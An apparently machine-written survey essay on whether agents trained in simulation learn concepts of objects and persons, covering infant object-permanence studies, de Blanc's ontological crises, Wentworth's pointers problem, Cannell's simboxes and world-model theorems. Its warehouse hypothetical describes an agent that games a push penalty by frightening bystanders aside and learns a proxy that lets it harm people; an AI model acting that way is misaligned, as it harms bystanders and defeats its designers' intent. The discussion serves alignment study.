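# Intuitive physics and object concepts in agents trained in simulation

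## What it means for a learned agent to have the concept of an object or a person

Psychologists use the term "intuitive physics" for everyday expectations about how solid things move, persist, collide and support one another. Babies show some of these expectations within months of birth. Artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether machines can acquire them too, particularly agents trained in simulation. Such an agent learns to act by trial and reward in a computer-generated world, without human descriptions of what is there. The question extends to causes, to other agents, and to persons, whom most human values concern.

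*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case, set in a virtual laboratory for animal-style experiments. The agent stands in a fenced square arena, 40 units a side. The experimenters freeze it in place while a green ball drops out of sight behind a blue wall, then let the agent move. It earns a reward for reaching the ball but loses 1/*t* points at each step, where *t* is the step limit, so the penalty over a full episode is one point. An agent with object permanence, which means treating an object as still existing while it is out of sight, should look for the ball behind the wall.

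### The simulator's record and the agent's ontology

When the ball drops behind the wall, the simulator's physics engine still represents it as an object, and only its position has changed. The agent has no access to this record. It receives its own speed and pixels from a single viewpoint, according to an earlier description of the platform, also titled *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), and during training it also receives reward. In its input, a patch of green shrinks and disappears.

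The training method is reinforcement learning. A neural network turns each image, often together with some memory of earlier ones, into an action. Over many episodes, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is a policy π, a rule for choosing actions from observations, that maximizes the expected total reward E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ]. That expression has no term for balls or walls. An agent may score well because it tracks the ball or because it has learned a rule like "go to where green last was", and if both earn the same reward, the objective doesn't favor either.

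Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, sometimes given the agent's own actions. A common design compresses the images into a list of numbers and predicts the next list from the current one and the chosen action. These numbers are called latent variables because the model infers them rather than observing them directly. Some physical quantities need more inference than others. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) separates those visible in a single frame, such as size, from those that show only over time, such as velocity, and those that show only when objects interact, such as mass. A hidden ball's position is missing from the current frame, so the model has to carry it forward from earlier ones.

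Here, an ontology is the set of kinds of thing that a system's internal model distinguishes and tracks. Programmers choose the simulator's ontology: balls, walls, ramps, an agent. The agent's ontology comes from training. It may match the programmers' list, be coarser, with a single latent variable for "green, to the left", or divide the scene in ways that no English word describes. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) ask what an object is *to an agent*, leaving aside the philosophers' question of what an object is. Theirs is the right question for a learned system, but it is easy to forget because anyone watching the arena on a screen sees a ball and an agent going to fetch it.

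Today's leading AI systems learn from an enormous body of human text, in which the world is already divided into balls, walls and people. Rutar and colleagues chart systems by how much they know about the world and how much they interact with it. Language models are in the corner for much knowledge and little interaction, and agents that learn in game engines are in the opposite corner. A language model learns the word "person" along with what people write about persons, but that doesn't establish how much it understands. An agent trained only on pixels and reward has no words, so researchers can't ask it what is behind a wall. Psychologists who study infants have the same difficulty, and many of the tests now used on machines began as tests on infants.

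### What developmental psychologists mean by an object

The most influential definition comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who proposed in *Initial knowledge* (1994) that young infants reason about material things by three principles. Cohesion means that a moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries. Continuity means that an object traces exactly one connected path through space and time. That path must also be unobstructed, so one solid thing cannot pass through another (solidity). Contact means that objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch. Spelke's earlier *Principles of Object Perception* (1990) divided the principles differently, into cohesion, boundedness, rigidity and no action at a distance. Rutar and colleagues add persistence, meaning that an object keeps its individual properties, so a green ball that goes behind a wall should come out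 green. On this account, neither a shadow nor the dust floating about a room is an object.

Spelke argues more broadly that these principles are core knowledge, meaning that they are present early, are not learned, and remain central to adult common sense. She gave two main arguments. One is that infants' earliest knowledge does not seem to be of what is easiest to see. Babies often see objects fall and coast, while continuity is hard to observe because objects leave view whenever the eyes move. Yet the young infants in her studies reacted to violations of continuity and not to violations of gravity or inertia. The other argument concerns how learning could start. To learn that unsupported objects fall, a child must already take the object that lost its support to be the same one that fell.

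The gravity half of the first argument is weaker than it first appeared. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) cites a 1993 experiment in which infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in midair and the box did not fall.

Jean Piaget observed that before about nine months infants do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that, for them, an object stops existing when it is out of sight. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suspected that infants failed because searching takes two coordinated actions, so they devised a test that required infants only to look.

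The experimenters sat 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. The screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees until the infants grew bored, a procedure called habituation. Then the experimenters stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, a trick with a one-way mirror made the screen appear to swing the full 180 degrees, passing through the box. The impossible event repeated the motion that had bored the infants, so a baby who forgot the box should have looked longer at the shorter, newer swing. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. In a control experiment, with the box to one side and out of the screen's way, that preference disappeared.

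This method, called violation of expectation, compares surprise at an impossible event with surprise at a matched possible one. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used the drawbridge experiment with younger infants and found the effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among those who habituated quickly. The infant study most similar to the case of the ball behind the wall is by Spelke and others (1992), which Margoni and colleagues also report. In that study, infants of two and a half months detected the violation when an object seemed to have rolled through an obstacle behind a screen.

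### Whether longer looking shows knowledge

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a deflating account of the drawbridge. Babies who have not finished taking in a sight tend to prefer more of the same, and the impossible event *was* more of the same. Their model makes the confound plain. Let *L* be the general level of looking, *S* the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, *B* the effect of a change in whether the box is there, and *P* the effect of impossibility. After habituation to the full swing with no box:

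- looking at the impossible event = *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*
- looking at the possible event = *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

Subtracting gives 2*P* − 2*S*. This is positive if babies notice impossibility (*P* above zero), but also if they know nothing about boxes and merely prefer the familiar swing (*S* below zero). To distinguish these explanations, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three different events and then tested each infant on four. They found that novelty and familiarity explained the infants' looking and impossibility did not. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as this account predicts.

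Margoni and colleagues, including Baillargeon, reply that familiarity should have produced the same preference when the box stood out of the screen's path, and it did not. They add that at three and a half months, the quick habituators, who had presumably seen enough of the familiar swing, looked longer at the impossible event, while the slow ones looked equally at both. A familiarity preference predicts the reverse. They also point to experiments with no habituation phase, in which infants had no earlier event to become familiar with. These are good replies, but they do not explain why the larger design found no effect of impossibility, and the drawbridge result on its own remains contested.

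The wider method has better support. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones (0.29 standard deviations). Visually new but unsurprising events added about 1.7 seconds (0.24 standard deviations). The response to unexpected events shrank with age, while the response to visual novelty depended on habituation, which suggests that the two are separate processes. One test found publication bias and another did not, and the harsher correction reduced the surprise effect to 0.17, still above zero. The analysis includes only papers from 2005 onwards, so it does not cover the original drawbridge experiment.

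That is decent evidence that babies react to something beyond new pixels, but it leaves open what exactly they expect. Psychologists still disagree about the method. Paulus (2022) urged the field to abandon it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool. Margoni and colleagues, who also defend it, hold that it gives only a yes-or-no result, and that a looking difference twice as large does not mean twice the surprise.

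The design of these tests carries over to machines, though none of this is evidence about machines themselves. The objection to the tests carries over too, since a network's prediction error can also rise merely because a picture is unfamiliar.

### Four grades of having a concept

The claim that an agent "has the concept of an object" can mean at least four things:

1. Behaviour: the agent acts as if the ball still existed, and goes round the wall to get it.
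2. Prediction: its model forecasts correctly, for instance that the ball will be there when the wall comes down.
3. Readable state: its internal activity carries the ball's location in a form that a researcher can extract.
4. Use: that internal state is what steers its choice of where to go.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to observe, but it is also the easiest to fake. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines object permanence purely in terms of behaviour, as acting as though objects continue to exist when the agent cannot perceive them. To try out a method of measuring it, the researchers wrote 30 artificial agents, including deliberate "fraudsters" whose sophisticated behaviour might look like object permanence but was not. An agent may also have object permanence and still fail a test because it steers badly, much as Piaget's babies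 may have failed because they could not coordinate two actions. Experimenters guard against this with a control task that has the same layout but does not require the ability under test, for example because the ball stays in plain view.

The usual measure of prediction is a surprise score, which is the model's prediction error on a video. It serves the same purpose as looking time in infant studies, where infants look longer at events that surprise them. The fairest comparisons use minimal pairs, which are two scenes that differ only in the feature under test. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), who built such a test in *IntPhys 2019*, warn that it does not measure how well a system can use what it predicts. Many of the systems tested this way never act at all. Prediction is still hard for them too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*,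 report that video generators still lose objects behind screens and make them reappear in impossible places.

Researchers look for a readable state by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity and predicts a given fact, such as whether the hidden ball is on the left or the right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A probe will succeed even on a network that only retains a trace of the last few images, because those images are enough to work out which side the ball is on.

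To show that an agent uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. They change the internal state that encodes "left" so that it encodes "right", then watch where the agent goes. If the agent now heads right, that state controlled its direction. Such use comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by acting on a belief about an object, and no infant experiment can test for it as directly.

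The grades are not rungs that a system must climb in order. On Baillargeon's reading, a five-month-old predicts correctly and fails the search.

### Objects, agents and persons

Suppose that a second creature, instead of a ball, runs behind the wall, and that food lies on the far side. The creature's last speed and direction are a poor guide to where it will go. It is better to predict that it will try to reach the food, go around whatever is in the way, and turn back if someone moves the food. Predicting this way means treating the creature as an agent, something that acts toward goals rather than only being moved by outside forces.

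Infants appear to distinguish people from objects early. Spelke found that they do not apply the contact principle to people, and accept that one person can affect another from across a room. Margoni and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which infants watched a small animated figure jump over a barrier to join a larger one. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the small figure still took the roundabout path than if it went straight. In the pooled data of Kunin and colleagues, infants were not measurably more or less surprised by odd behaviour from agents than from objects.

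The concept of a person requires more than the concept of an object. Spelke's criterion is that a person must choose its actions, and she notes that if people discover a machine is moving a human-looking body, they conclude that it is a robot. That criterion is close to simply being an agent. In the sense that matters for human values, a person is an agent that has its own experiences and interests, so things can go well or badly for it.

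The difference affects what a simulation can test. The simulator records the ball's position, so a researcher can check the agent's predictions or internal state against it. For agenthood, the researcher can look up the second creature's goal in the program that controls it. The simulator usually has no comparable record for personhood. A simulated rival may have a reward counter, but this is only a crude proxy for interests and doesn't represent experience at all. An agent with no concept of a being that can be harmed could therefore predict the rival's every move and score as well as an agent that had one.

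## Why human values depend on the agent having these concepts

Most of what people want from a machine that acts in the world concerns people and objects. When they tell it "give Anna her medicine", "leave the vase alone" or "do not hurt anyone", they assume that it represents Anna, the vase and other people. An agent trained in simulation starts with pixels and a reward, and its concepts are whatever it learns from them during training.

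People can't directly observe another person's pain or whether a vase in the next room is still whole. They infer such facts from light and sound, so the facts are latent variables in their models of the world. A goal about these facts is a function of those variables. An agent can use the goal to rank its plans if its own model contains the same variables or equivalents. Without them, the goal is undefined for that agent, just as the advice to "castle early" is undefined in draughts.

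### Bodies and persons in human thought

P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) is a classic defence of the premise that human thought centres on people and things. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, set out to describe how people actually think about the world, not to improve how they think. The first half of the book aims to establish "the central position which material bodies and persons occupy among particulars" (quoted in Williams, *Mr Strawson on Individuals*, 1961). A particular is an individual item, such as this chair or last night's thunderclap, as opposed to a general property like redness.

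The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* reconstructs the argument as beginning with a listener who has to work out which item a speaker means. If they can't both see the item, the speaker must describe it, but a description alone might also fit a duplicate somewhere else. The description therefore has to connect the item to something present, ultimately through place and time. For example, "James I" refers to the man who came to the throne in 1603, counting back from today. Because people move about, they can keep track of these places and times only by recognising objects and places they have met before.

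Strawson then asked which kinds of item people can pick out without relying on some other kind. They can pick out material bodies this way, but not pains, because they must first pick out Mary to pick out the pain in her leg. Events usually depend on another kind of item too, as with the fire in *that house*, and so do the unseen entities of physics. Tracking the ball behind the wall also requires recognising a body as the same one after a gap, so on this account something like object permanence underlies human thought about particular things of every kind.

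Persons are the other basic particular. Strawson argued that people can think of experiences as their own only if they are ready to credit others with experiences too, and that they can pick out others only if those others have a location in space. He therefore rejected Descartes's view that "I" names something distinct from the body. *Strawson's Concept of Person* quotes his definition of a person as a single individual to which both states of consciousness and bodily characteristics apply. He called this concept primitive, meaning that people do not assemble it from separate concepts of body and mind. If he was right, designers should not expect an agent that has the concept of a body to form the concept of a person by adding one more property.

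Paul Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons* (2009), finds some of the main arguments of that chapter dubious but considers Strawson's description accurate and insightful. The case about artificial agents depends only on that description, not on the stronger claim that every possible mind must think this way, which Strawson did not make. He imagined a creature that can only hear, and so has no experience of space. He seems to have thought that it could still conceive of things existing independently of it if a continuous "master sound" played the role that space plays for people. A mind with different inputs might therefore not share our basic particulars.

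Some values are less clearly about physical objects, such as honesty, fairness, or caring about mathematics for its own sake. But honesty requires a speaker and a listener, and fairness requires people to be fair to, so an agent with no concept of a person lacks something that both values depend on.

### When the model changes and the goal does not

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studied an agent that replaces its model of the world. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. The goal refers to things that the new model lacks, so the agent cannot plan until it has translated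 the goal into the new model's terms.

His translation procedure applies to finite state models, in which the world is in one of *n* hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action *x*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A matrix *T*ˣ for each action gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each reading given the new state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have the same actions and readings but different states. The utility function *U* scores how good each state of O₀ is, but it isn't defined for the states of O₁.

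To score the new states, de Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state of O₁ into a set of probabilities over the states of O₀. The score of a new state *j* is then the average score of the old states *i* that it maps to:

*U*′(*j*) = Σᵢ φ(*i* | *j*) *U*(*i*)

The hard part is choosing φ. It should depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states, and it should match the models exactly when their structure is the same. De Blanc therefore added a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹ (not necessarily a true inverse), and asked how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one translates the present state into the old model, takes the action there, and translates the outcome back. A good pair of maps gives nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The sensor readings should agree too, and all of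 this should hold in both directions. He chose the maps that minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another (zero means a perfect match). The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which would make the matrices impossible to multiply. The form above follows de Blanc's description in words.

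In de Blanc's worked example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values. Each run made small improvements until none was left. The first five columns below give the best map the search found, and the last two give the scores that follow from that map.

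| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right end of the old corridor maps to the right end of the new one, as most people would expect. That goal was easy to translate because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models. The last column shows the map applied to a goal that de Blanc did not consider, standing in old cell 3. New cell 4 gets the full score and the middle cell gets about half, although the original goal was either met or not.

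The map fits loosely in the middle of the corridor. An agent that steps right from the new middle cell always reaches new cell 4, but predicting through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 for cell 5 and 0.14 for staying put. So even the best map may be poor, yet it always yields a score, because φ has to send every new state somewhere and the procedure cannot return "no counterpart". In practice, an undefined goal may therefore turn up as an arbitrary one, which is harder to notice.

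De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it required too much computation for large models. He also considered defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. Agents trained in simulation usually do the same, so their reward is always defined. De Blanc objected that builders care about changes in the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may try to manipulate. With a reward-trained agent, the designers therefore face the crisis, because their goal is defined in their own model and they must find its counterpart in a model that training produced.

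### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes the two-sided version, in which a human has the values and an AI has a different model. He models the human as an ideal reasoner whose world model is a causal graph, a network of variables *X* with arrows from causes to effects. The reasoner chooses the action *a* that maximises E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)], its expected utility from taking that action. Only a few of the variables are sense data. The rest, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, and *u* depends mostly on those.

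Two features make *u* difficult to give to an agent. First, people want the true values of the variables to be good, not just their estimates of them. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. Second, people care about strangers they will never meet or think about. Their models can omit those strangers' happiness, because choosing an action only requires estimating what it would change.

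Translation into another model can then fail in several ways. The variable may match nothing, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. Or the AI may learn people's estimates instead of the facts. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves in the news but miss the killings in other worlds, so the AI concludes that they prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions directly does not help much, because they cannot foresee the consequences and their models leave out some actions, as a premodern thinker's would have left out genetic engineering. Watching what people do is also not enough, because a person's choices do not affect most strangers and so cannot show how much the person values those strangers' happiness.

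These cases reflect a dilemma. An AI that plans with the human's model takes on the human's mistakes, but if it plans with its own model, that model may lack the variables that *u* needs. Wentworth compares learning values without those variables to learning to imitate grep, a text-search program, without access to any text. He makes an exception only for systems that purely imitate humans, which have other problems.

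Wentworth thinks that some variables correspond to something real. "Tree" names a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. Objects in Spelke's sense are good candidates for such variables because their cohesion and continuity help any observer predict what happens next, though this doesn't show that training leads a network to them. Persons are a harder case. Treating a creature as having goals improves prediction, but Wentworth points out that values also depend on internal differences between things that look the same, such as a smile and a rictus grin. If two beings look and act alike, an agent has no predictive reason to distinguish them.

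### Having a concept and pointing to it

Whether the agent's model contains a counterpart of the human concept is a separate question from whether a designer can identify that counterpart and make the agent's goal depend on it.

The agent's model needs a counterpart to the human concept. If two situations differ only in whether a person gets hurt, and the model represents both by the same state, then any goal computed from that state gives them the same score. The agent needs the counterpart even if designers write a reward that reads the person's position from the simulator's records. Such a reward is well defined without a person in the agent's model, but the agent still chooses its actions with that model, so it cannot reliably foresee which actions will lose it the reward. Outside the simulator, there is also no record to read.

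Having a counterpart to a human concept is not enough to make an agent care about what the concept refers to. A confidence trickster understands very well what his victims want and fear, and uses that knowledge to rob them. An agent may likewise represent people in detail because that helps it win. Designers can at least use the word "person" to tell a language model what they mean, although the model may understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. With an agent that learned from pixels and reward, they can either reward the right behaviour and hope that the right concept ends up guiding it, or search the network for the variable that represents the concept and connect it to the goal themselves.

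### Do not harm the bystander

An agent in a simulated warehouse might earn reward for delivering parcels quickly. Crates and bystanders both block the aisles and slide aside when the agent pushes them. The designers want the agent not to harm bystanders, and their causal graph links a push to a fall, then an injury, then pain. The agent represents crates and people with the same state, "obstacle ahead", and its graph links a push only to a clear aisle and then a faster reward.

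The designers could translate their goal following de Blanc, by scoring a push as the average over everything an obstacle might be, weighted by how often each possibility occurs. Suppose one obstacle in twenty is a person and the rest are crates, and that pushing a person scores −100 and pushing a crate scores 0. Pushing an obstacle then scores 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 0 = −5. If a push saves time worth 6 points, the agent gains 1 point on average, so it pushes every obstacle, including people. If the time saved is worth only 4 points, the agent goes around every obstacle, including crates. A large enough penalty makes it avoid all obstacles, but changing the penalty can't make it push crates and spare people, because its model doesn't distinguish them. Avoiding all obstacles doesn't keep people safe either. The agent could still trap someone in a cold store by parking across the only door,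 because its model represents this only as parking.

Suppose instead that the designers use the simulator's record to deduct 100 points whenever the agent pushes a bystander. The agent now scores higher if it can tell people from crates. But if every bystander in training wears an orange vest, it can score just as well by avoiding orange things as by recognizing people. An agent that learns to avoid orange things behaves perfectly in that warehouse, then pushes a woman in a grey coat in the next one. It also still loses no points for blocking the cold store, unless a programmer thought to list that as a harm.

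In the final case, the agent has a proper concept of a bystander as a being that has goals, can be injured and tries to avoid injury. Its predictions improve at once. It now predicts that people will jump aside if it drives at them fast enough, so it frightens them out of the way to clear the aisle without the contact that triggers the penalty. The agent has a variable for harm, but that variable isn't linked to how it scores plans. The designers can add the link by hand only once they know which variable it is.

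### Raising agents among other agents

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, is more hopeful. He proposes raising agents in simulated worlds among other intelligent agents, with whom they must cooperate and compete. Each agent has to predict what the others will feel, intend and plan, so its world model will develop smaller models of them and their goals. Cannell concludes that designers get the learning of others' values "for free". It then seems simple in theory to replace the agent's own utility function with a weighted average of the utility functions it attributes to the others, *U* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*Û*ᵢ.

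In effect, he assumes that the concept will exist and that the difficulty is in pointing to it, which he calls a circuit grounding problem. The circuits that represent other agents' utility could form anywhere among billions of neurons, and only after an unknown amount of learning, so nobody can wire them up in advance.

Cannell thinks that evolution faced this problem too, and probably solved it by "correlation-guided proxy matching". An inborn circuit carries a crude version of a concept. For instance, a baby's first face detector responds to little more than a smiley face. As the learning part of the brain develops a far better face circuit, the two circuits tend to fire together, and this correlation guides the inborn circuit's connection to the learned one. Unlike evolution, designers could train some early agents, inspect their networks to find the circuits that represent others' utility,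 and install trimmed copies as proxies in the next generation.

Until the connection forms, the agent needs some other motive. Cannell suggests empowerment, which roughly means keeping one's future options open. Switching away from empowerment too early may leave the agent with poor models of others, while switching too late may produce a powerful selfish agent.

Cannell would test candidate designs in "simboxes", sealed simulations whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer and where magic replaces technology. In one scenario, the winning agent must choose whether to sacrifice its life to revive and empower all the others or keep permanent power to their detriment. This is a design sketch, not an experiment. The nearest evidence he cites is 2021 work by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, who trained agents in simple environments to increase other agents' options. As he notes, those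 agents had no complex learned world model, so the work did not have to solve the grounding problem.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, thinks proxy matching is very much on the right track, but expects it to be harder to copy than Cannell does. He explains that the brain's inborn face detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and that a mouse's detector of incoming birds responds to an expanding dark blob in the upper field of view. Detectors this crude can attach to the right concept only if the surroundings supply the right examples, which they failed to do in the case of the orange vest in the warehouse. Byrnes also guesses that human social instincts consist of something like 30 separate reactions, while Cannell may expect about five. He describes their disagreement about locating the circuits by inspection as one between "maybe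 it will work" and "maybe it won't work".

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about what the agent should aim for. Cannell argues that an agent need not learn human values in detail if it aims to empower humans, since people with more options can pursue whatever they value. Byrnes replies that people want options so they can use them for things like friendship, beauty and fun, and that an agent devoted to human empowerment would have a reason to stop them from doing so. It might replace trust and friendship with a more efficient system of automatic contracts, and remove the feelings too. Cannell answers that the agent would also have a model of people's short-term wishes, and a conservative model of "humanity" that keeps it from changing people too much. That is a reasonable answer, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made empowerment attractive, because the agent now needs a good concept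 of a person to keep people recognisably human.

It is doubtful that a simbox would teach that concept. Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) finds a fair amount of promise in the approach, but describes a hypothetical agent that loves everything it classifies as human and passes every easy test of telling humans from agents that humans don't value. The agent might still fill the world with beings that look like flourishing humans but lack some hard-to-observe inner quality. The review also notes that a simulated village may expose many kinds of psychopathy but not how an agent treats outsiders, and that simulating a larger society needs more computing power. A commenter on the review objects that the test is useless unless the other inhabitants are already intelligent and humanlike, and that nobody will have such inhabitants without first copying human minds into computers.

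Language models have weakened that last objection, because designers can now fill a simulated village with characters that talk and plan much as people do. But this behaviour does not settle whether the characters have experiences, so an agent trained among them might never have to distinguish a being that suffers from one that only acts as if it did. The characters also expose the agent to human language, unlike an agent that learns from pixels and reward alone.

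## Whether training must produce object concepts: the theoretical arguments

Cannell assumes that an agent raised among other agents will come to model them. Several theorists have tried to prove similar claims, that any agent good enough at its tasks must have certain information about its world, whatever its design. Others have proved how much information an agent can leave out and still get the maximum reward. All of these results concern idealised agents in small mathematical worlds. They are compatible because what an agent must represent, and what it can leave out, depends on its tasks.

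### What a hidden ball demands of memory

Three identical cups sit at places 1, 2 and 3 on a round turntable. An agent watches a ball go under one of the cups, waits, then lifts a cup and earns 1 point if the ball is there. As long as the turntable stays still, an agent that remembers only where it last saw the ball and an agent that represents the ball as still existing while hidden both earn the point every time.

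In some episodes, the lights go out. Just before they do, the agent sees the turntable stay still, start to turn clockwise or start to turn anticlockwise, each in a third of these episodes. In the dark, a turning table moves every cup by one place, so a ball last seen at place 1 may be at place 1, 2 or 3 when the lights return. The agent that remembers only the last-seen place lifts the cup at place 1 and earns a third of a point on average, no better than guessing. The agent that uses the table's motion to update the ball's position still earns 1. If a share *p* of all episodes include a blackout, the average difference is 2*p*/3 of a point per episode. With blackouts in three of every hundred episodes, that is 0.02 points, which could easily be too small to affect what the agent learns.

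The blackout rules out one shortcut but leaves others. An agent can also score perfectly with a table of nine entries, one for each pairing of last-seen place and direction of turn. For five blackouts in a row, each with its own direction, the table would need 3 × 3⁵ = 729 entries, even though the ball can still be in only three places. An agent with limited memory therefore does better to update the ball's position than to store the history.

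Control theorists call the ideal summary of this sort a belief state. They model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in a hidden state *x*, the agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to *x*′ with probability *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*), and the agent receives an observation *o* with probability *Z*(*o* | *x*′). The belief *b*(*x*) is the probability of each hidden state, given everything the agent has seen and done. After each step, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

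*b*′(*x*′) ∝ *Z*(*o* | *x*′) Σₓ *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) *b*(*x*)

Suppose the turntable sticks one time in ten. An agent that saw the ball go under the cup at place 1, and then saw the table start clockwise, should have the belief (0.1, 0.9, 0) over the three places. If it lifts the cup at place 2 and finds nothing, it can rule out that place, so the belief becomes (1, 0, 0) and the agent should try place 1.

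Classical results from 1971 and 1998 established that an agent *can* act optimally by consulting its belief alone. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that they do not establish that it *must*, and proves a bound that narrows the gap:

*δ̄* ≥ *q* · *c*(*γ*)/2, where *c*(*γ*) = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*)

The proof uses pairs of histories that end in the same observation, together with bets on what the agent would see next if it took certain actions. The agent's average regret, *δ̄*, is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible score. *q* is the probability that, for a randomly drawn pair and bet, the agent's memory is identical after both histories even though the bet wins with probability at least ½ + *γ* after one and at most ½ − *γ* after the other.

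When the lights return, the table looks the same whether it turned or stayed still. If the table never sticks, the bet "the ball is at place 1" is certain to win in one case and lose in the other. That puts *γ* near ½ and *c*(*γ*) near 1, so an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases loses at least half its score on such bets. If the evaluation never includes such a bet, *q* and the bound are both zero.

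Real networks show some sign of following this pattern. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks with memory to estimate future reward. As the networks learned, their internal activity shared more information with the correct belief about variables that mattered for the task, and less with the belief about variables that did not.

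### Competence at many goals

The best-known argument that agents need world models is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper's agent receives a goal along with its view of the world. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, where *n* is the goal's depth, or a choice between several such sequences. An example of a sequence is "reach this state at some point, then that state on the very next step". The agent has failure rate *δ* if its chance of success on every goal up to that depth is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible.

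The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that its choices are not random. Under those conditions, anyone who can query the agent's choices can compute an estimate *P̂* of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another, with

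|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The method makes the agent choose between incompatible goals. With the sticky turntable, one could ask for ten attempted turns and have the agent's first move commit it to either "at most *k* succeed" or "more than *k* succeed". If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance of more than eight successes is 74% and the chance of more than nine is 35%. A good agent therefore chooses "more than *k*" when *k* = 8 and "at most *k*" when *k* = 9, and this switching point reveals the success rate.

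The guarantee is much better for common events than for rare ones. With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal without a world model.

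They also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank at about the rate the theorem gives.

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices encode the model, which does not show that the agent plans with it. Three other limits matter more for objects and persons.

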